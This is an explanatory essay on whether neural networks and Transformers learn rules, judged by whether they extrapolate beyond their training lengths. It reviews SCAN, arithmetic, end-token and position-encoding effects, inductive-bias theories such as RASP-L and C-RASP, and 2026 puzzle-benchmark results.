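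The puzzles have validity constraints, which are rules that the whole answer must obey. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A program replays the model's moves and rejects the answer at the first illegal move.

Utsho and colleagues define reasoning collapse as a sharp drop in success as complexity rises. If Acc(λ) is the success rate at complexity λ, the collapse threshold is the point of steepest change:

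λ* = arg max |dAcc(λ)/dλ|

Averaged over all puzzles and models, the steepest drop came between levels 3 and 4. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved levels 1 and 2, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a complete, readable answer in nearly half its attempts. On one type of logic puzzle, GPT-5 Pro succeeded at every level up to 6, although most other models began to fail at level 3.

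Before testing, Utsho and colleagues said that a gradual decline would indicate genuine algorithmic reasoning and an abrupt breakdown would indicate pattern matching. They saw abrupt breakdowns and concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

This conclusion is weaker than the ones from SCAN and gSCAN. Almost any falling curve has a steepest point, so finding a threshold doesn't show that performance fell abruptly. The levels are also only ranked by difficulty, and the size of the drop between levels 3 and 4 depends on how much harder the designers made level 4. Most importantly, nobody outside the developers knows which puzzles were in the training data, so the hard levels may not lie above the training range. Utsho and colleagues also observed that models sometimes stated a puzzle's rules correctly and then broke them, which raises the question of what counts as having a rule.

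### The argument in steps

Written out for the adder, the argument is:

1. The rule for addition determines the answer to every sum, whatever its length.
2. The network gets nearly all sums right up to the cut-off and nearly all sums wrong above it.
3. A learner that has the rule would also carry it out correctly on longer sums.
4. Therefore, the network does not have the rule. It has learned something else that gives the same answers within the training range.

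The argument is valid, and its first two premises are easy to check because one is a fact about addition and the other is a test result. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Nogueira and colleagues state it outright when they say that a model that had learned the rules "would have no problem correctly adding or subtracting arbitrarily long numbers".

Taken literally, the third premise is false of people. Most adults who learned long multiplication at school know a method that works for numbers of any length. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, while multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. Someone who gets 99.9% of these products right and makes no mistakes in the adding will get about 99% of the short problems right but only 67% of the long ones, and nobody would conclude that they don't know how to multiply.

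Defenders of the view have partly conceded that failure can reflect a system's limits. Marcus notes that every finite system, including people and computers, has limits, and that these cannot be used to choose between theories of how the mind works. Lake and Baroni say they would not necessarily expect even people to manage very long action sequences.

The argument can still work if its third premise is weakened to the claim that a learner that has the rule would not get much worse exactly where its training data stop. A person's slips depend on how long the problem is, not on whether the longest problem in their schoolbook had 4 digits or 6. The argument then depends more on where performance breaks down than on whether it does.

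The control described earlier, a comparison network trained on longer cases, can test this view. Nogueira and colleagues' largest model had an accuracy of 1.000 on 60-digit sums when trained on sums of up to 60 digits, so 20 digits should have been well within its ability. The SCAN configuration that scored 13.8% on long commands scored 99.7% on the random split, where the training set included long commands. Both failures are therefore evidence that the networks had not learned the rule. By contrast, the low scores of Hupkes and colleagues' LSTM and convolutional networks are weak evidence, because the comparison networks trained on longer cases did about as badly. Nobody outside the developers can make this comparison for the 2026 puzzles.

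Even the modest premise is open to doubt, because a network might add digits correctly but lack something else that longer sums require. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, each digit came with a marker for its place, such as "10e17", and a 20-digit sum includes markers that never occur in sums of up to 15 digits. One model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the markers of a 60-digit answer in the right order down to 10e38, jumped to 10e27, and then continued correctly to the end. Skipping places in a number is a different error from adding two digits wrongly. A defender of the view could answer that keeping track of places is part of knowing how to add.

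## The view that failure comes from details of the model and the test

A network has to add the digits, keep track of its position in the number, end the answer at the right point, and handle anything else that comes with longer cases. A failure in any of these can reduce the score to zero.

Researchers who stress such faults argue from a comparison between two networks that are trained on the same cases and differ only in a detail unrelated to the rule. If one fails above the cut-off and the other succeeds, then the training data were enough to learn the rule from, and networks of this general kind can learn it. The first network's failure is therefore no evidence that they can't, though this doesn't show that the failing network learned the rule. The argument holds only if the detail really is unrelated to the rule, and most of the dispute is about whether it is.

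The test can be at fault as well as the network, and SCAN's length split is the best-known example.

### The pattern missing from SCAN

In SCAN, "walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over, which takes eight actions. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24. The training set stops at 22 actions, so it has no "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" commands with "walk", "jump", "look" or "run". (It does contain "turn around left thrice", which takes only 12.) Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that these missing commands occur in about 80% of the test set. The exact figure, calculated from SCAN's grammar, is 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands.

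A gap like this can cause failure even when the test commands are no longer than the training commands. *Rearranging the Familiar* trained an LSTM on SCAN commands that often included "around left" and "right" but never "around right". The LSTM got 2.5% of the "around right" commands correct. When the training set had "around right" with every verb except "jump", an LSTM of the same design got 98.4% of the "jump around right" commands correct.

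SCAN's length split therefore tests both length and new combinations. To separate the two, Newman and colleagues made ten more splits with cut-offs from 24 to 40 actions. The number of training commands that contain the missing pattern rises from 0 at cut-off 22 to 712 at cut-off 26. Their LSTM scored 16% at cut-off 22 and 61% at cut-off 26, although the longest test commands had 48 actions in both cases.

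### The end-of-sequence problem

When SCAN's training examples are limited to 22 actions, the end-of-sequence token never appears later than just after the 22nd action, so a network can reduce its training error by learning to predict it there. If the network then gets the first 22 actions of a 30-action answer right and stops, it scores zero on exact match.

Lake and Baroni had already tried forcing their trained networks to continue to the right length. Newman and colleagues suspected that the token does harm earlier, during training. They trained pairs of networks on the same data, one with the token at the end of every example and one without. For SCAN, they then tested both networks with what they call a length oracle. They let each network write past the end of the answer and cut the output at the correct length, so the score depended only on the actions.

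Their simplest task uses sequences of nested brackets of two kinds, such as ( [ ] ). Wherever a bracket can close, the network has to give the right kind more than 80% of the probability it assigns to closing brackets. The task never requires the network to stop. All the networks were perfect at training lengths, and the table gives the median score of five runs at about ten times those lengths.

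| Maximum depth | Training length | Test length | Trained with the token | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

To find out why, Newman and colleagues looked at the hidden states, the lists of numbers that an LSTM carries from one symbol to the next. In the bracket task, these states form clusters, each corresponding to a particular set of open brackets. Training with the token stretched the clusters, and the hidden state moved from one end of a cluster towards the other as the sequence went on. The network was in effect tracking its position in the sequence, which helps to predict the end. Beyond the training length, the states moved past the ends of the clusters and the network began to get brackets wrong. Without the token, the clusters were much less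 stretched.

On SCAN, the hidden states failed in a different way. Once the end token became the most likely next symbol, the state stopped changing. If the tester forced the network to continue, it repeated its last action or wrote unrelated ones. This evidence is weaker because the plots capture less than 30% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with over 60% for brackets.

The scores on SCAN are clearer. With a cut-off of 40, where every test command requires 48 actions, a Transformer trained with the token scored 0% under normal scoring and 97% with the length oracle. It could produce almost all of the right actions and only failed to stop in the right place. Arguably, it still had not fully learned the task, because a SCAN command determines exactly how many actions to take.

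The oracle can also reveal part of the answer. Suppose a network can carry out "around left" but hasn't learned how many times "thrice" repeats it in this pattern. If it keeps circling until the tester cuts it off, its answer will be correct whenever the pattern occurs only in the last part of the sequence, as it does in 1,512 of the 3,144 commands that contain it. If the network also got every test command without the pattern right, it would score 58%. At cut-off 22, the networks trained without the token scored 58% (Transformer) and 61% (LSTM), and Newman and colleagues saw the LSTM complete "thrice" commands by repeating its last few actions. The match may be a coincidence, but scores at this level don't show that either network had learned to interpret the new combination.

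In German-to-English translation, removing the token made little difference on sentences longer than those in training. Scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation. Newman and colleagues suggest that real sentences contain other clues to length, which the networks pick up with or without the token.

### Absolute and relative positions

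A Transformer compares symbols in pairs, and the basic comparison ignores their order, so most designs add information about position. In absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, or list of numbers, which the network combines with the symbol there. In relative encoding, the comparison depends on how far apart the two symbols are.

A network that learns its absolute position vectors from data cannot learn the vectors for positions beyond the training length. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) show in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that these vectors never enter the calculation during training. Much the same happened in Marcus's experiment with even numbers, where the last input was always 0, so its weights never changed.

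Rotary encoding, a common relative scheme, rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose q is the vector at position n, k is the vector at position t, and Rₙ is the rotation for position n. The comparison is then

(Rₙq)ᵀ(Rₜk) = qᵀRₜ₋ₙk

Only the distance t − n is left, so a rule such as "look three places back" works the same way anywhere in the sequence.

Singh and colleagues trained very small networks on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols to copy the second-to-last symbol. With learned absolute positions, accuracy dropped to about 7% as soon as the sequences were longer than in training, close to the 5% expected from guessing. With rotary positions, accuracy was still 83% at length 48.

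The decline to 83% has a separate cause. The network divides a fixed amount of attention among all the symbols, so each extra symbol takes a little from the right one. At length L, the right symbol's share is

a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

where r is the average attention to a wrong symbol, as a fraction of the attention to the right one. By the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to their results, the share falls from about 87% at length 16 to 54% at length 48. On average, the network still attended most to the correct place at every length they tested. Here a falling score goes together with an intact rule, which is awkward for anyone who infers a missing rule from failure alone.

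### SCAN with relative positions

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, kept the end-of-sequence token but changed the position encoding and tried sharing weights between layers. A Transformer's layers normally have different weights, so the model may have to learn the same operation again in each one. With shared weights, whatever it learns in one layer is available in all of them.

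The first row of the table gives the number of training commands that contain the pattern missing from the original split. These numbers follow from SCAN's grammar. The other rows give median exact match over five runs, without a length oracle.

| Cut-off | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commands with the pattern | 0 | 8 | 200 | 712 | 1,160 | 2,120 | 3,016 |
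| Absolute positions | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Absolute, shared layers | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relative, shared layers | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At cut-off 26, the Transformer that Newman and colleagues trained with the token scored 0%. A Transformer with relative positions and shared layers scored 100% on the same split. This is very clear support for the view, because neither change gives the network any information about the meaning of "around" or "thrice".

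At cut-off 22, however, both networks with relative positions stay at 20%, and at cut-off 24 both score 12%. Commands without the missing pattern make up 19.8% of the test set at cut-off 22 and 12.5% at cut-off 24. A network that got all these long commands right and every command with the pattern wrong would get about the same scores. Total scores can't prove that this happened. If it did, relative positions completely solved the length problem, even on the original split, but did not help with the new combination. Csordás and colleagues draw a similar distinction and consider unseen combinations the remaining problem.

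Accuracy also improved on other datasets. On the productivity split of PCFG SET, Hupkes and colleagues' Transformer had scored 0.50. Longer training raised this to 0.65, and using relative positions with shared layers raised it to 0.85. On COGS, accuracy rose from 35% to 81%, largely because Csordás and colleagues did not stop training early based on in-range scores. But on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, which test new combinations, average accuracy rose only from 19% to 20%.

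### Repairs from 2026

Recent work has found similar effects from the training procedure. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, studied weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step.

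They started with a checkpoint of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, that had trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens (4K). They limited some of its layers to looking back 4K tokens, then continued training at the same length. They tested the model on needle-in-a-haystack, which requires finding one fact in a long text, and on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks. Scores are out of 100.

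| Continued training with | Needle, 4K | Needle, 8K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout moved | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

Dropout usually comes before normalisation, so the random zeros affect the rescaling, and the next layer receives systematically different values in training and in use. Vasylenko and colleagues moved dropout to just after normalisation. With this change, the model got a perfect score on the needle test at 64 times the training length, where weight decay scored zero, as did dropout in the usual place. The results on RULER are more modest, and the model lost about nine points inside its training range.

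Training for longer can also lower scores on inputs longer than those seen in training. In a smaller model that Vasylenko and colleagues trained on sequences of 2K tokens with weight decay, RULER scores at 4K to 8K tokens peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* studies networks that apply the same three layers repeatedly. A simple choice is to apply them once per input symbol. The alternatives are to vary that number at random by up to five during training, or to let the network learn when to stop. Stopping is separate from the end token, which the network still has to produce. The models trained on lengths below 20, and the table shows their average exact match in per cent on lengths from 20 to 60.

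| Task | One loop per symbol | Random variation | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Balanced brackets | 34.2 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Listing each symbol once | 64.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Copying | 43.8 | 54.4 | 41.3 |

Learned stopping also made addition more consistent. When the tester picked the best number of loops for each case, the standard deviation between runs was 9.9 points with one loop per symbol and 2.7 with learned stopping. In the same comparison on copying, the standard deviation fell from 13.2 points to 2.7, but average accuracy also fell, from 68.7% to 43.2%, because the runs had settled on a worse way of copying. Addition is also far from solved, since average accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits, even with the best number of loops.

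### The reply that each repair supplies a preference by hand

Defenders of the missing-rule view can answer that these repairs build in part of what the network was supposed to learn. A designer who chooses relative positions has decided that distance matters and absolute place doesn't, and one who shares weights between layers has decided that an operation should work the same way at every stage. People made these choices after seeing what failed, and the network didn't discover them from its data.

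Which fix works depends on the task, and this supports the view. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained Transformers of three sizes, with nine treatments of position, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Different tasks needed different encodings, and no combination of model size and treatment of position solved binary addition. Current theories of which tasks suit Transformers don't explain why the encodings needed differed by task. A relative encoding can also be the wrong choice. Singh and colleagues tested ALiBi, which favours nearby symbols by a fixed amount. At length 48, models using it scored about 97% at copying the symbol one place back but only 11% to 13% at copying the symbol two places back. Rotary encoding may itself impair length generalization, according to Jerad and colleagues (2026), whom Henry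 and colleagues cite.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) directly measures how well an encoding matches a task. It fits a single attention unit to the pattern the task needs at the training length, applies the same unit to longer inputs without retraining, and calculates the fraction of cases in which it still attends to the right place. Across 2,625 measurements on trained models, this fraction separated the pairs of encoding and task that extrapolate from those that don't. The designer's choice of encoding can therefore largely determine whether a model extrapolates.

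Still, the reply proves less than it seems to. A preference for relative distance is very different from a rule for carrying out commands, and the changes that Csordás and colleagues made helped with navigation commands, string editing and arithmetic. People also chose the designs that failed, such as numbering the positions and training networks on an end token, and some repairs only undo those choices. Newman and colleagues removed the token. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leaving out position encoding is best for length generalization, and the looped networks also have none. These repairs are hard to describe as adding a preference by hand.

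Changing the training data alone can help. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, extended SCAN so that a command can contain any number of "and"s and "after"s. They trained the same Transformer with different maximum command lengths and tested it on commands up to twice as long. Accuracy was around 15% when the training maximum was 62 and over 80% when it was 250.

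The reply is strongest on new combinations, where the repairs had little effect. At cut-off 24, SCAN's training set includes "walk around left thrice" as a command on its own. The networks with relative positions still scored no higher than if they had failed every longer command with that pattern, including "walk around left thrice and jump", which is one action longer. A learner that could combine the separate rules for "around" and "right" would need no examples of "around right". The LSTM in *Rearranging the Familiar* could learn the phrase from examples with one verb and apply it to another, but it needed 64 examples to reach about 70% and 512 to reach its best score.

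## The view that the learner's built-in preferences decide what happens above the range

Relative positions change which function a network learns when more than one fits its training data, whether they are a repair or a hint from the designer. On a third view, an extrapolation test measures only which of those functions the network learned.

Both f and g fit the adder's training data, so the data alone can't explain why training produces one and not the other. The learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the data, explains the rest. Every learner has one, because without a preference it would have no basis for answering a 20-digit sum one way rather than another. The bias comes from the network's design, its starting weights and the training method, and often nobody chose it deliberately.

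The score on sums above the cut-off then shows whether the learner's bias matches the target. It doesn't show whether the network "understands" addition. Suppose someone wants a network to imitate a machine that drops every digit beyond the fifteenth before it adds. The target is now g, but the training sums are the same. A learner that always ends at f would fail this test and one that ends at g would pass, but it would be odd to say that the second understands more. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, write that "all bets are off for generalization" on a part of the input space that training left out.

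The view has little content until someone can work out what a given learner prefers. Researchers have done this for a few kinds of network.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The simplest networks pass their inputs through layers of units, and in many of these networks each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, one layer of these units computes a sum of terms a·max(0, wx + b). Each term is flat on one side of a bend and sloped on the other, so the graph of the sum is a chain of straight segments. Training moves the bends to where the data curve. The final segment continues in a straight line forever past the last bend.

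Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, train such a network on x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9:

| x | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, x² | 9 | 16 | 36 | 100 |
| Network, 6x − 9 | 9 | 15 | 27 | 51 |

The gap between x² and the line 6x − 9 is (x − 3)², so the error grows with the square of the distance from the cut-off. More data from the same range doesn't help, because the network can still only continue in a straight line beyond it. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends moved to better places.

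Any network with finitely many bends must become straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved something about how quickly this happens. Take a two-layer ReLU network f with any number of inputs, pick a direction v, and move out from the origin to the point tv. As t grows,

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β

for every h > 0, where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps, which no real network does. But Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions outside the training range.

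These networks can therefore extrapolate a function only if it is nearly straight along every ray from the origin. In the experiments, they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at zero but is straight along each ray.

A ReLU network may fail to extrapolate even a linear target. It can have a different slope in each direction, so examples with positive x alone don't determine its behaviour for negative x. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the network converges to a linear target everywhere if the training data cover all directions. When they held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the range were much larger.

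A network's built-in preference depends on the type of unit it uses. Networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, could extrapolate the tanh function but not the other functions. Networks with two layers of units that square their input could extrapolate a quadratic, but networks with four layers could not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

A designer can also build in the part of a task that isn't linear. One standard method for finding shortest routes repeatedly updates each point's distance by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connection and taking the smallest sum. If the network's design already takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn to add. Xu and colleagues found that networks built this way worked on larger graphs and on connection lengths absent from the training data. An ordinary network could learn to approximate the minimum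 within the training range, but the approximation would not hold beyond it.

### The criterion of exactness

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues drew a general criterion from results like these. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. By this criterion, an approximation fitted to the data is not enough, however accurate it is inside the training range.

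They distinguish representability, meaning the network can compute the target function exactly, from observability, meaning the training data determine which of the functions it can compute is the right one. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and if its training range includes the bend at zero, it extrapolates with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its training range covers only three of them, the data don't determine where the other forty-seven are.

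The criterion is hard to dispute if a model must be right at any distance, since it comes close to requiring that the model compute the right function, but it is too strict for useful extrapolation. Rocha and colleagues note that a network whose output levels off will stay close to a target that also levels off, even if it has learned nothing about that region. They also trained a network on x² with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in Transformers. It roughly followed the parabola out to 6, twice the training range, but at 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

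Tasks with symbols as answers leave even more room for approximation, because a network that must choose one of ten digits only needs to give the right one the highest score. One example is the small copying networks with rotary positions, whose attention thinned out as sequences grew.

### Low-degree functions

Abbe and colleagues study functions of inputs that are either 1 or −1. Suppose the target is x₁·x₂, and x₁ is always 1 in training. Then x₂ alone fits the data perfectly. The two functions give opposite answers whenever x₁ is −1, so a learner that has learned x₂ is wrong on every such input.

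Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The function's degree is the number of inputs in its largest product, so x₁·x₂ has degree 2 and x₂ has degree 1. Abbe and colleagues find that, among the functions that fit the training data, several kinds of network tend to learn the one that puts the least weight on high-degree products.

A majority vote of three shows what this does. The target is

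(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

which has degree 3. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, a function of degree 2 fits equally well:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

On the missing votes, where x₁ and x₂ are both −1, this equals 2x₃ − 1. If the third voter votes 1, the result is 1, although the majority voted −1.

The same preference explains a well-known failure to extrapolate. Parity is the product of all the inputs, each 1 or −1, so it depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Suppose the number of −1s is the complexity variable and the training cases have at most one. With two inputs, the target is x₁·x₂, but x₁ + x₂ − 1 also fits every training case and has a lower degree. When both inputs are −1, which is the only case above the cut-off, this alternative gives −3 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that with more inputs and a higher cut-off r, there is always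 an alternative of degree r or less, and that a learner with this preference will choose it over the full product.

The preference for lower-degree functions arises because products of more inputs need larger weights. In the first type of network analysed, only the last layer learns, and training that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights. With d inputs, a product of k of them requires the sum of the squared weights to be on the order of dᵏ, so training strongly favours lower degrees. The preference has also been proved for two kinds of purely linear network. For Transformers the evidence is experimental. With 15 inputs, they learned functions very close to the lowest-degree ones.

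But the preference isn't universal. Standard networks with several hidden layers kept part of the high-degree solution, as did some Transformers in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. When Abbe and colleagues gave such a Transformer no information about position and held the first input at 1, it learned 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. With the two inputs in most other positions in the sequence, it learned the simpler function.

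*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the low-degree prediction is wrong. They trained a Transformer to say whether all of 20 bits were 1. In training the last five bits were always 1, so the lowest-degree function ignores them. On test cases where the only possible zero was among those five, ignoring them would give 50% accuracy, but the Transformer scored 100%. Abbe and colleagues answer that this is a boundary case, because every input matters to the target. In their tests with a product of four inputs, a Transformer nearly recovered the full product when there were no other inputs, but the low-degree preference returned when they added a few irrelevant inputs.

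### Short programs for Transformers

Zhou and colleagues explain their result by a different kind of simplicity. They consider a function simple for a Transformer if it has a short program in a language made of operations that Transformers perform easily. A Transformer can check all 20 bits in one step by searching for a zero, and skipping the last five would complicate the search.

Their language is RASP-L, a restricted version of an earlier language, RASP. A program can transform every symbol in a sequence at once and gather information from earlier positions that meet some condition. It can't contain loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

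The RASP-L conjecture is that a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single Transformer can compute the right answer at every length.
2. That computation has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them.

The last condition rules out shortcuts like g. In one task, the network counts from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of many lengths extrapolated well, while those trained on a single length didn't extrapolate at all.

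| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy a sequence without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
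| Copy a sequence of only two symbols | No | Fails |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance at 5 symbols beyond training |
| Parity | No | No better than chance at 5 symbols beyond training |

The two copying tasks are the most instructive pair, because to a person they are the same task. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows, which works at any length. If symbols repeat, as in a b a a b, the symbol just written occurs in several places, so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead.

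The link between short programs and learning is open to doubt. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a large Transformer with random starting weights will find a short program just because one exists, and suggests that it would instead mix many computations together chaotically. Zhou and colleagues admit that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, and that they can't predict how far beyond the training range a network will succeed.

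### C-RASP and its idealised learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that no RASP-L program can solve a given task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, therefore use C-RASP, a fully defined language. C-RASP programs can count the earlier positions where a condition holds, and can add, subtract and compare these counts. C-RASP has since become the standard tool for this kind of analysis, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

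Checking whether brackets balance takes only a few lines:

opened(i) = number of opening brackets up to position i

closed(i) = number of closing brackets up to position i

bad(i) = closed(i) > opened(i)

A C-RASP program can test whether brackets balance by checking that equal numbers have been opened and closed by the end, and that at no point have more been closed than opened. Deciding which of two symbols is more common is even easier. No C-RASP program exists for parity, addition or copying arbitrary strings.

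For copying and addition, the proof considers how much information must pass between the two halves of an input of 2N symbols. Huang and colleagues show that in any computation of the right kind, the second half needs only about a constant times log N bits from the first. This is enough to pass on a few counts, but copying an arbitrary string of N symbols requires information about every symbol.

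The guarantee of success applies to an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner starts with the Transformers that can read n symbols, keeps those that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one that is as simple as possible or nearly so. Complexity here includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen Transformer is also right on all inputs of up to n symbols. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one eventually fails on some training input.

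In practice, no network is trained on all of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and no training method is known to find the simplest network that fits. The guarantee also doesn't specify how large n must be.

Still, the predictions did well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On 17 simple formal languages, the networks succeeded on the 13 that have a program and failed on the other four. One of the four only requires remembering whether the last symbol other than e was an a or a b. LSTMs do well on all 17 in earlier work, so the difficulty depends on how well the learner suits the task. The successes show only that some setting extrapolates, because the researchers chose each network's settings partly by its performance on inputs of up to about 100 symbols.

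### How the predictions fared in October 2026

Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions of seven theories in experiments that varied model size and position encoding. They trained 27 designs with five seeds each, and counted a task as solved if any trained network stayed above 90%, after adjustment for guessing, at every size up to eight times the training maximum. In a separate experiment, they trained networks of a single design directly on inputs of each size.

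The table compares the C-RASP predictions with both experiments.

| Task | Predicted to extrapolate | Solved long inputs after training on short ones | Solved long inputs after training on long ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether all (or any) bits are 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All (or any) of a few fixed bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of a few fixed bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
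| One kind of bracket, any depth | Yes | Yes | No |
| One kind of bracket, limited depth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two kinds of bracket, limited depth | Yes | No | Yes |
| One lookup (what followed this symbol before?) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two lookups in a row; three in a row | No | No | No |
| Two kinds of bracket, any depth | No | No | No |
| Parity; binary addition | No | No | No |
| Three questions about graphs | No | No | No |

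C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome on 13 of the 16 tasks. Five of the other theories were right on between 8 and 10, and the last, which applies to only six of the tasks, was right on five. Networks failed on 10 tasks, so always predicting failure would have scored 10. C-RASP was the only theory covering all 16 tasks to beat that score.

The last column makes the result less impressive as evidence about extrapolation. On all eight tasks where C-RASP correctly predicted failure, networks that trained on long inputs failed as well. The cut-off may therefore have had little to do with it. Parity is the clearest case: with eight bits there are only 256 possible inputs, and the networks still got just 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. The only tasks that networks could learn at full length but could not extrapolate to were the two with brackets of limited depth, and C-RASP got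 both wrong. (The comparison is rough, since the networks that trained on long inputs all had the same design.)

Some of the successes also rest on very few runs. For one kind of bracket nested to any depth, only one run out of 135 succeeded. This supports using C-RASP to predict whether a solution exists, but hardly to predict what training will usually find.

The C-RASP predictions did not carry over to large language models. When five of these models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were correct for 12 of 17 tasks, while predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 15.

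### Does the view explain too much?

A critic can object that no result could count against this view, because any success at extrapolation can be attributed to a bias that matched the target and any failure to a bias that didn't.

The reply is that the particular theories yield predictions before the test, and these can be wrong. C-RASP's predictions were wrong on three of 16 tasks, and the low-degree theory's prediction failed on the 20 bits. But a correct prediction about parity or addition is weak support, because researchers knew that Transformers struggled with both before anyone proposed RASP-L. Correct predictions about the effects of changing a task are more convincing.

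Ordinary addition is hard to program because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. Zhou and colleagues made a short program possible by having the network write the answer backwards and labelling the digits so that it could match them up. Most runs that trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the labels but the usual order of digits, no run could handle those carries. For parity, they had the network write down a running result after each 1, and every run that trained on inputs of up to 40 bits was perfect on 50-bit inputs.

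The theory also correctly predicted a case where writing out intermediate steps would hurt extrapolation, contrary to the belief that doing so always helps. A short program can find the most frequent symbol, but no short program can produce the intermediate steps that Zhou and colleagues chose. Networks that had to write out those steps extrapolated worse, even when only the final answer was scored.

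Changes to the network also support this view. RASP-L has no loops, but *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes Transformers that use more loops for longer inputs. They extrapolated better than standard Transformers on tasks such as copying, parity and addition, which can all be done by repeating a short program many times.

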